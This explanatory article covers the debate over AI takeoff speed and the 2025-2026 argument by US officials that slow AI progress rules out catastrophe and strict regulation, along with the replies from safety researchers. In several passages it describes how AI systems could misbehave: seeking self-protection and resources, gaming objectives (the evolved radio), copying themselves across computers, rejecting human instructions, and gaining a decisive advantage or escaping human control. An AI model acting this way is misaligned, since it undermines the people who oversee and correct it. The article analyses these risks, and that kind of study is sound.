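# Fast takeoff and catastrophic AI risk in policy arguments from slow AI progress

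## Takeoff speed, timelines and the pace of AI progress

Takeoff is the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. Some researchers expect it to take days or months, because AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement. Others expect it to take years, and many people doubt that it will happen at all. The question reached US politics in August 2025, when officials and commentators, including the White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, began to cite the absence of explosive progress as evidence against warnings of catastrophe. Their reasoning, called the slowdown argument here, is that unremarkable progress means there will be no fast takeoff, that without a fast takeoff there is no serious risk of mass death or lasting loss of human control, and that strict rules on the most advanced ("frontier") AI are therefore unnecessary.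 The argument depends heavily on what "slow" means.

The idea of an abrupt takeoff goes back about sixty years, to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he did not treat the explosion mainly as a danger. In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the prospect of very rapid self-improvement, nicknamed "foom", against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts, which they later collected as a book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014)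 includes a chapter on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom's formula, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* covers, sets the rate of improvement equal to optimization power (the design effort going in) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the problem resists that effort). If AI systems supply a growing share of the effort while recalcitrance stays constant, improvement accelerates. Bostrom also linked speed to power, since a project that pulls far enough ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower everyone else.

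### What takeoff can mean

By 2021 the word covered several claims at once. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, pulled them apart. He starts from two levels of frontier capability: A, which is already beyond the systems of his day, and B, which is much higher and riskier. Takeoff is the move from A to B, and it comes in variants:

- **Fast takeoff:** the move happens very rapidly.
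- **Discontinuous takeoff:** the move happens much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- **Concentrated takeoff:** one actor or group ends up with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else. The "actor" may be a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.
- **Intelligence explosion:** feedback loops driven by AI produce explosive growth in frontier capabilities, at least for a while.
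- **Recursive self-improvement:** one particular system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again, and so on.

A fast takeoff could be continuous, distributed among many actors, and driven by something other than AI feedback, as Carlsmith points out. People often talk as if speed came with discontinuity, concentration, and AI feedback. Suppose, hypothetically, that some measure of AI capability has doubled every four months for five years. One more year on that trend would bring an eightfold rise, which is fast by any ordinary standard but involves no break in the trend. If six companies are on the same trend within a few months of one another, none has a commanding lead. And if the growth comes from investors paying for more chips, it doesn't require AI systems to improve one another.

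Carlsmith takes from Bostrom a different example of speed without feedback, the "hardware overhang". Here the world has already built a great deal of computing power when somebody finds the missing piece of software. Capabilities then shoot up as soon as the new program runs on the existing machines. (That case probably would be discontinuous.)

An intelligence explosion also needs more than a feedback loop, because the feedback can die out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains this by adapting a number from nuclear physics, *k*, to mean the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If *k* is one half, a first gain of 1 leads to further gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". If *k* is slightly above 1, growth compounds slowly enough to give people some chance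 to react, which he calls "combustion". If *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, the result is an explosion.

The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a control rod in steps, and after each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. After the last step, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Growth was this slow because fission releases a small share of its neutrons after a delay. If the same *k* had come from the immediately released neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew only the earlier readings, and none of the physics, would have seen nothing but reassuring plateaus until the last step.

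Yudkowsky says he does not intend this as an argument by analogy. It would be a poor one, because Fermi could calculate when his pile would go critical and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI research. The example still shows why a record of gradual improvement, taken alone, is weak evidence about what happens once AI systems do much of the research, but it gives no reason to think that *k* for AI is above 1.

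### How fast a slow takeoff would be

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measurable definition of slow takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Takeoff is slow, by this definition, if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) return to the definition in a published discussion that quotes much of the essay.

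Each of these intervals corresponds to a growth rate. If output doubles in *n* years at a constant annual rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| about 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row shows the ordinary growth from which Christiano starts. World output has never grown at anything near 19% a year. If output is 100 when a slow takeoff begins, it grows to 119, 141, 168 and then 200 over four years. Under the definition, the one-year doubling can follow immediately, which takes output to 400 at the end of year five, compared with 116 at 3% growth. So an economy could quadruple in five years and still count as having gone through a slow takeoff.

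Christiano expects this path because he thinks somebody will build a worse version of any powerful technology first, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would still change the world. Economic history seems to fit the pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any doubling in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the arrival of farming. Growth has sped up enormously since then, but with no further cases. The early figures are guesswork, and AI need not follow the precedent.

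Yudkowsky rejects economic growth as a measure of takeoff speed. He mainly expects output to keep growing at around 5% a year until a superhuman AI abruptly kills everyone, so that neither kind of doubling comes first. He argues that regulation and slow adoption limit the economic effect of weaker systems. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time. He also thinks that some abilities matter only past a threshold. An AI able to conceal 95% of what it is doing would wait to act until it could conceal everything. If he is right, steady economic growth is not evidence for or against a fast takeoff, and his theory is hard to test in advance because it predicts nothing unusual until the last moment.

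The two also disagree about Christiano's slogan that "slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano assumes a fixed arrival date for superintelligent AI. If that date is 2040, a slow takeoff means upheaval during the 2030s, while a fast one leaves the 2030s fairly normal. Yudkowsky objects that the date isn't fixed, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. Each point seems correct under its own assumptions. A legislator doesn't know the arrival date, and so can't tell from "slow takeoff" alone whether the effects will come sooner or later.

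The terms "slow" and "fast" have added to the confusion. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, so much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate in Bostrom's scheme. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* predicts that readers will take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is further away, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of takeoff, avoided the labels and estimated its length. As Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the estimate was roughly three years from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them, which is gradual by the standards of this debate.

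For policy, the useful distinction between fast and slow takeoff is whether institutions can respond while it is happening. A takeoff lasting days to months counts as fast because it could end before a legislature finished its hearings. One spread over years counts as slow, even if it outpaces every earlier economic change.

### Timelines and release schedules

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes timelines, which estimate when AI will reach a given level, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once drew them as a two-by-two matrix, with short or long timelines on one axis and slow or fast takeoff on the other. He said that many at his company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest. In that scenario very capable AI arrives soon without a fast takeoff, so evidence against a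 fast takeoff is not evidence that such AI is far off.

Timelines and takeoff speed may still influence each other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for Altman's preference for that path (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The post concedes that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, if anyone could choose them. It argues that waiting lets unused computing power accumulate, and that a developer who later used all of it could produce a sudden jump. One commenter replied that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that no company can choose it. The two sides disagree about what determines takeoff speed, but neither equates an early date with a fast takeoff.

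In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra separates takeoff speed from timelines by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI improves itself to vastly superhuman levels within months while physical technology barely changes, and only then delivers centuries of inventions in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop starts only once machines have also automated the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. That takes longer and produces visible signs along the way, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk hold a third view, on which automating science speeds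 research up modestly or merely stops it from slowing down. They expect no takeoff, which is a much stronger claim than expecting a slow one.

Product releases are a worse guide than either. Companies choose when to give a system a new version number, and the size of the improvement depends on how long they waited. If a capability doubles every six months (again an invented figure), a developer that releases a model every two years will present a sixteenfold improvement each time. A developer that releases one every month will present a gain of about 12%, and its customers may think little has changed, even though both developers are progressing at the same rate. Comparing rates of progress requires comparing systems a fixed time apart on the same tasks.

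### Three meanings of "slow"

Somebody who calls AI progress slow may mean that capabilities will plateau near their present level. This is the only reading on which takeoff never comes. It needs evidence that improvement has stopped or is about to stop, and a disappointing product is not enough to show that. Even if capabilities did plateau, people would still have the existing systems, and more people could start using them.

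"Slow" may also mean steady, with capabilities rising each year and no sudden jump. Steady progress can eventually reach any level of capability that a jump could, though people often describe progress this way to play it down. Christiano's slow takeoff is one form steady progress could take. Steady progress now doesn't rule out a fast takeoff later, because it may stay steady only while humans do nearly all the research.

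The remaining sense is later arrival, meaning that highly capable AI comes decades from now rather than within years. This is a claim about timelines. Later arrival gives governments and researchers more time to prepare, which may matter a great deal, but it is compatible with every kind of takeoff on Carlsmith's list. The explosion Good described would be no less abrupt if it started in 2070. Carlsmith assumes none of his five variants when he argues that misaligned AI poses a serious risk.

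OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, the Center for AI Safety judged it state of the art in most respects, but not a step change over rival systems or OpenAI's own recent models. It looked like a step change compared with GPT-4, released in March 2023, but OpenAI had shipped many of the improvements one at a time in between.

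## The argument from slow progress to light regulation

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks published the best-known version of the slowdown argument on X. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, using a mocking name for people who warn of catastrophe. He said their story was "predicated on a 'rapid take-off' to AGI", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves every rival behind and soon has godlike powers. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on benchmarks, companies repeatedly overtaking one another with new releases, and each model developing its own strengths. *David Sacks is correct*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the whole post and endorses it. The blogger liked GPT-5 but took it as evidence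 against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the "notion of imminent AGI" distracting, harmful, "and now effectively proven wrong", and said he would write about it separately. The blogger Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, quotes the statement and complains that the only reason he has heard for this view is GPT-5.

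### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the slowdown argument goes like this:

1. New AI models improve on earlier ones by modest amounts, and rival companies' models perform about equally well.
2. So no fast takeoff is under way.
3. The warnings of catastrophe depended on a fast takeoff.
4. So AI poses no serious danger of catastrophe.
5. So the government does not need strict rules for frontier AI.

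Sacks says that rival models cluster together and that this is the opposite of the takeoff the warnings assumed. He reports "strong improvement" in quality and price, which he calls "the stuff of great engineering", and does not say that progress is slow. The idea that the gains were modest came mainly from public disappointment with GPT-5, and readers have combined it with his point about clustering.

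Sacks is more guarded about the danger than his opening line suggests, and "no serious danger" is a stronger claim than he made. He thinks the "apocalyptic pronouncements" don't fit the evidence, but he also worries about a union of corporate and state power. He ranks this as the most likely dystopian outcome, though he thinks strong competition makes it harder. Three months earlier, he had discussed superintelligence growing beyond human control on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, he counted this among the "legitimate things to worry about" but objected that people were hyping it far beyond the evidence.

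The August post draws no conclusion about frontier rules, so anyone who cites it as an argument against regulation is adding that conclusion themselves. Sacks comes closest when he warns that governments could turn companies' "Trust & Safety" work into censorship. Journalists made most of the connection to regulation. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, wrote in *Fortune* that Sacks saw humanity "firmly in the driver's seat". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a December 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes Sacks and Krishnan side by side. It places them in a camp that fears overregulation and now sees a chance to change how the country approaches AI safety. That is a reasonable reading of their politics. Sacks has opposed new AI rules before and since the post, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic, the developer of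 the Claude models, of using fear to capture its regulators.

Krishnan's sentence is about timelines. He mentions neither takeoff nor clustering, and someone could agree with him that AGI is far away but expect an intelligence explosion when it comes. His claim also depends on what "imminent" means. If it means within six months, or perhaps a year, Zvi finds the claim reasonable, since GPT-5 did reveal something about what OpenAI had in preparation. Zvi objects when people defend the claim in that narrow sense and then plan policy as if AGI were decades away. At the end of August 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still thought that developers could build very powerful AI by the end of 2026. Zvi said he would be very surprised if that happened. But the forecast had 16 months left to run, and one product release could make it less likely without disproving it.

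### Other people who reason this way

The mood was also changing outside the White House. In August 2025, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that technology executives were talking less freely about AGI. Sam Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful. The inference from slow progress to no takeoff also appears on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members take AI risk seriously. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that progress looks slow and incremental and is not laying the groundwork for an intelligence explosion.

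*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first circulated in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, studies such reasoning systematically. It uses interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form show on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Two language models independently summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it. At each stage, a third model compared the two versions with the source and wrote the final one.

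The models also sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. When a speaker seemed to rely on an unstated premise, the models added it, and about three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such addition. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them.

The process produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then had the models group chains that relied on the same causal story. These are some of the main ones on each side:

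| Causal story | Side | Chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans | Pessimistic | 14 |
| Technology outpaces human oversight | Pessimistic | 11 |
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 |
| People design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave living things | Optimistic | 6 |

The ten chains that deny a near-term path come from ten different speakers, so the idea isn't limited to one guest. Their premise is close to Krishnan's because it also concerns when superintelligence might arrive. But ten is a small number, and podcast guests are not a sample of policymakers. The counts also cover only conclusions about risk, not how many speakers went on to oppose regulation.

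The study also analyzes an argument that Yann LeCun made in an interview while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thinks people overstate risks such as rogue superintelligence, because AI will develop gradually and countermeasures will develop with it, as they have for earlier technologies. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Koçak and colleagues compare this with the view of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. One source of the disagreement is whether AI capability will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Settling that question would also resolve four other disagreements between the two men.

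LeCun's argument is better than the one in Sacks's post because he explains how gradual progress would make people safer, by giving them time to build defences. His conclusion depends on a forecast that progress will stay gradual. This fits the wider pattern in the study. Across the opposing pairs on existential risk, present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Causal claims accounted for 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts for 26%. Two people could therefore accept everything Sacks reported about the models of August 2025 and still disagree about a takeoff.

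### Whether clustering rules out a takeoff

Sacks's reasoning about rivals holds for the present. If one company had already gone through a rapid takeoff, its competitors could not have kept overtaking it. The companies did keep overtaking one another, so none of them had gone through a rapid takeoff.

The clustering of rival models in 2025 is much weaker evidence against a future takeoff than against one already under way. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think it will begin when AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Before then, they expect what everyone else expects, with companies hiring from the same pool of researchers, buying similar chips and releasing similar products. Suppose someone gives a later takeoff a 20% chance, and thinks rival models had an 80% chance of clustering in 2025 if a takeoff is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. Seeing the clustering should lower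 their estimate from 20% to about 18%. (The numbers are invented, but any similar pair gives a similarly small change.) The estimate would change a lot only if they believed that the future winner of a takeoff should already have been far ahead.

Some people did believe in something like the scenario Sacks attacks, in which one project gets so far ahead that no other project matters. Having five well-matched companies makes this less likely, because if the leader is only a few months ahead when AI begins to automate research, its rivals may reach the same stage soon afterwards.

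But a lead of a few months might be enough. If a capability doubles every *d* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a three-month lag and a doubling time of a year, that factor is 1.19, and most customers would consider the two models equal. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lag makes the leader eight times as capable. Companies that were close in capability before the takeoff would spread apart during it, even though the lag in months stayed the same. The lag might also shrink, because rivals copy ideas and hire one another's staff, and LeCun's confidence depends on that. Current benchmark scores can't show which effect would be stronger.

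Competition and recursive self-improvement can coexist. The commentator Prakash Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, and puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In the debate that Shapira published late in 2026 as *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan gives competition as his reason. He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that this will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He may be wrong about the danger, but he uses Sacks's premise about rivals without assuming slow progress. On his view, several companies could go through a takeoff together.

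Sacks also points out that models are specialising in personality, modes, coding and maths. He takes this as a sign that no single model is becoming all-knowing. This matters less than it seems, because AI research relies heavily on coding and maths. A model that was exceptionally good at programming could speed up AI research a great deal, even if it had a dull personality.

Sacks's most useful evidence against a takeoff is a remark he makes in passing while discussing jobs, that people still had to give the models context, prompt them heavily and verify their output. If that remains true of AI research, human labour limits how fast the research can go. Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the other 20% at their old pace. The work then takes a fifth of the time, so research runs five times faster, and a better model can't speed it up further unless people hand over more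 of the work. If AI does 95%, the limit is 20 times. The limit therefore depends on the share of research that people still have to do. That share was large in 2025, and Sacks gave no reason why it had to stay large.

Sacks hedged this claim, writing that "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change" and repeating towards the end that nobody could guarantee the balance would last. There he meant a commercial change, in which the market shrinks to a few companies once the investment boom ends. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes the hedge and adds that a competitor that doesn't exist yet could beat all the current ones, as Google did in a search market that had looked settled. Neither Sacks nor Axios discusses the possibility that AI systems might later take over AI research, which is the change that would matter most for a takeoff.

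### Whether incremental releases rule one out

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because of its launch. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, written the week after Sacks's post, lists a broken router (the software that picks which model answers a question), tight usage limits and an unpopular change of personality. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things". OpenAI had also led the public to expect that each new GPT number meant a much larger model, trained with far more computing power. GPT-5 was not significantly larger than its predecessors, and Transformer argues that OpenAI would once have called such a refinement something closer to 4.5.

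Zvi quotes a commentator, writing as Prinz, who makes the same point with dates. OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, a reasoning model from four months earlier, or waited another four months and given it to the experimental system that had just reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The public would have seen a different jump, but the research would have been identical. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had looked cleaner because OpenAI released only one model in between and had little outside competition.

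The time-horizon measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, is a better test of progress than product names. METR records how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer reports that GPT-5 fell exactly on the exponential trend of earlier models. This is good evidence against a plateau in August 2025. It is also evidence that no sudden acceleration had begun, so Sacks and his critics agree on that narrow point.

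A model's score on this measure can rise faster than its practical value. In August 2025 METR published research on code that AI agents had written earlier that year. The code often did what the task required, but developers couldn't use it as it stood because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. This finding gives some support to people who found GPT-5 underwhelming in daily use, but it doesn't support the claim that a takeoff can't happen later.

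### AI progress in 2026

Over the following year, people building AI systems began discussing recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Patel recorded a conversation with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill about developments at the frontier, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He published it under the line "We're nowhere near the ceiling."

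Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further later in the year, announcing that "superintelligence is arriving". Wang wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human ability, and greatly speed up work in biology, weapons and economics. He thought people might lose control of the process, and he urged the whole industry to change course. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said that Claude helped him find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The claimed proof was still unverified when Wang posted.

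Wang knows more than most people about what Meta is building, but his claim was a forecast about future models rather than a measurement. A correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not settle the matter either. It would demonstrate extraordinary mathematical ability, but designing a better AI system also requires large experiments, which take time and chips even when the ideas are excellent.

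There are also reasons to doubt that AI-driven progress would sustain itself. Thane Ruthenis, replying to Zvi in September 2025, had tested the best available models on mathematical research and programming and found them weaker than he had expected at acting independently and at "actual understanding". He became more confident that language models will not scale to AGI, and he expected the growth in computing power to run out first. But he thought that if METR's trend continued to tasks longer than a month, such models might automate AI research of the existing kind, which could still end in human extinction. He gave about a 20% chance to a group of scenarios that included both extinction and less dramatic transformations.

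Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the main thing missing was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He argued that adding it might not require larger models and that nobody knew how hard it would be. If it were easy, Ruthenis's forecast about computing power would matter much less. Both were judging the models of 2025, so their impressions of what AI could do are now old, but the disagreement over whether AI research needs more computing power or better ideas doesn't depend on any one model.

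Narayanan, the optimist who expects self-improvement within a year, doubts that it will be very powerful and compares the doom scenario to a perpetual motion machine. Self-improving software still has to run in data centres, which cost money. This is an argument about Yudkowsky's *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement produces. If every gain in software soon runs into a shortage of chips, *k* stays below 1 and the process dies out, even if AI does much of the research. If better software uses existing chips much more efficiently, *k* could rise above 1 for a while before anyone builds another data centre.

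So a company that automates half of its research has not shown that progress will sustain itself, because by the earlier arithmetic the other half limits it to twice the old speed. Better evidence would be a series of improvements that each took less time than the last, without a matching rise in spending on people and chips. Wang's warning and the Riemann claim are not evidence of that kind, but they make it hard to keep treating the reception of GPT-5 as conclusive evidence of where AI is heading.

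### What Sacks and Krishnan have said since

Krishnan left the government in June 2026 and told the *Financial Times* that the administration would not introduce formal licensing for AI, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports. 凤凰网科技's *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, says he thought a central agency would slow the AI revolution by forcing companies to hire lawyers before they could release a model. In the remarks reported there, he neither repeated nor withdrew the claim that events had disproved imminent AGI.

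The same article reports that a few weeks before the interview, the US government had cited national security to make Anthropic withdraw its most powerful model, Mythos, and to make OpenAI delay GPT-5.6. The administration was therefore using emergency powers to hold back particular models even though it refused to license AI models. It had evidently decided, without waiting for a takeoff, that a model could be too dangerous to release.

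Sacks, too, has kept his conclusion, and he gives other arguments for it. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that models would wait in line for approval, China would win, and large companies would capture the regulator. These objections would be just as strong if AI were improving very fast, and the one about China would probably be stronger. Rebutting the slowdown argument therefore doesn't rebut his case against regulation.

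In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and left responsibility for safety with the developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). That month Basu named the president's approach after Sacks's podcast and called it "accelerationist" (*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, 2026).

By December, Sacks was describing a danger that sounds much like the ones he had mocked. Freedom Bunker quotes his "biggest worry", that a frontier company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, including those of its creator. "It seems like a recipe for Frankenstein to me," he said. He blamed Anthropic's approach to training Claude. The scenario doesn't require one company to pull far ahead of the others or superintelligence to arrive suddenly.

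## How safety researchers replied

Safety researchers answered the slowdown argument in two ways. Some said that progress had not slowed. Others said that their case had never depended on speed, so even a real slowdown would not refute it. The two answers are compatible, but "speed" is ambiguous. Krishnan's claim was about how soon AGI will arrive and Sacks's was about takeoff, so an answer to one may not address the other.

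### Denying that progress had slowed

Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, one of the earliest replies, came out the day before Sacks's post and disputed the researchers who were already announcing a plateau. Its author had himself called GPT-5 a "surprisingly incremental release". He conceded that it scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier o3 and ChatGPT Agent on several coding benchmarks, and far below Grok 4 on a set of puzzles that people find easy.

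He changed his mind because GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times more computing power than the previous model in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. GPT-5's modest gains were therefore weak evidence of what another hundredfold increase would do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that OpenAI's whole plan had been to build bigger models, so if it had stopped, it presumably knew they were no longer worth the money. Zvi thought OpenAI had made an ordinary economic choice to use its chips to serve more customers and let the model reason for longer. Both explanations fit the decision. Marcus has a point that a method can keep working and still become too expensive to continue, which would produce a kind of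 plateau.

METR's measurements are better evidence, because they don't depend on guessing OpenAI's motives. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person two hours and seventeen minutes, a record at the time. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called the general trend rapid and GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". Even if progress only continued at that rate, with no sudden jump, models would manage tasks lasting several days within a couple of years, and Barnes did not think the world was on track to "safely handle" them.

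Zvi added some historical comparisons in posts from August and September 2025. Peace in 1911 would not have disproved a 1906 warning that the risk of war between the great powers was growing. Nor would a warning about Covid in November 2019 have been a false alarm because nobody you knew had caught it by the following February. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a few quiet months as a refutation, but it could also protect a warning from all evidence unless the person giving it says roughly when they would admit they were wrong. Zvi did offer a tentative date, picking 2031 for AGI when pressed for a single year, and he treated AGI in 2026 as practically impossible.

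He also pointed out that, while company advertising had overstated AI progress, forecasters had mostly underestimated it. In 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. One unlikely event is weak evidence that the forecasts were poor, but the superforecasters had also given probabilities of only 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached on three standard benchmarks.

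Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also told *MIT Technology Review* for its December 2025 article that progress had not slowed. Capabilities kept rising through 2026, which supports his answer over the claim of a plateau.

Pointing to a steady trend is still an incomplete answer to Sacks. The trend suggests that AGI may not be far off, but Sacks had accepted that the models were improving and had denied only that a takeoff was happening. Arguing only about the pace of progress also leaves unchallenged the idea that slower progress would be safe. Anyone who relies on this answer has to repeat it after each disappointing release.

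### Denying that the danger depends on imminence

A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* asked 20 people who worry about AI whether the disappointments of 2025 had changed their minds. According to his account on his own site, Obsolete, most said their estimates of when dangerous systems would arrive had moved slightly later over the previous year. They remained as committed as before and still generally wanted stronger regulation.

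Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote *Human Compatible*, told the magazine that the case for safety "isn't about imminence". He compared the situation to an asteroid due to hit the Earth decades from now. Nobody would suggest waiting until the year before impact to start thinking about it. David Krueger, another AI researcher, complained that people attribute assumptions to him that the case doesn't need, such as that dangerous AI is very close.

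Russell's asteroid comparison is a good answer to Krishnan. If the danger is real, its distance in time is no reason to ignore it, especially when nobody knows how long the preparations will take. But the comparison assumes that the danger is real. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but no similar calculation shows that people will lose control of advanced AI. The comparison also doesn't answer Sacks, because an asteroid arrives all at once. Someone who believes that AI will improve gradually, with plenty of chances to correct mistakes, will think the comparison doesn't fit.

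Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, put more weight on how much AGI timelines had already shortened. People had long expected AGI to be many decades away, but by late 2025 most predictions ranged from a few years to 20 years. A delay of a year or two is small compared with that change. Toner said that even a possibility of AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on safety.

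The reporter noticed what he called "near contradiction" among the people he interviewed. They were glad of the delay ("Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish) but frustrated by officials who cited slower progress as a reason to do less. These reactions are consistent, because the extra time helps only if people use it, and the officials were arguing against using it. Suppose that learning to control superintelligent AI takes 15 years of work (an invented figure, and the real one might be much longer). If such AI arrives in 5 years, researchers will be at most a third of the way through. If it arrives in 20 years, they can finish as long as they start within the next 5.

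Ladish's relief shows that Russell's phrase goes a little too far. The danger may exist whether AGI is 5 years away or 30, but its size depends on the date, which affects how much people can learn beforehand.

### The same reply in 2015

Safety researchers were arguing before GPT-5 that the danger of AI doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. On 30 November 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks, published *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015). Krakovna complained that sceptics dismissed every concern about AI because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion was fairly likely but not inevitable, and she would have considered general AI an existential risk even if she had known that an explosion was impossible. Her argument also didn't depend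 on general AI arriving soon, since she gave 2050 as the typical expert estimate.

Krakovna listed six other sources of danger:

- Researchers, companies and governments all gain from building more powerful AI quickly, and these incentives don't stop at human level.
- Almost any goal gives an advanced AI system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, such as more data centres.
- AI systems may do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to evolve an oscillator on a circuit board produced a makeshift radio, which picked up the required signal from nearby computers.
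- Nobody can easily write down everything that people care about, and a system that optimises an incomplete list may push whatever is missing to an extreme.
- An AI system could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. People understand what evolution "wanted" from them, and eat sugar anyway.
- A general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers. Keeping it offline would be inconvenient, so many researchers might not bother.

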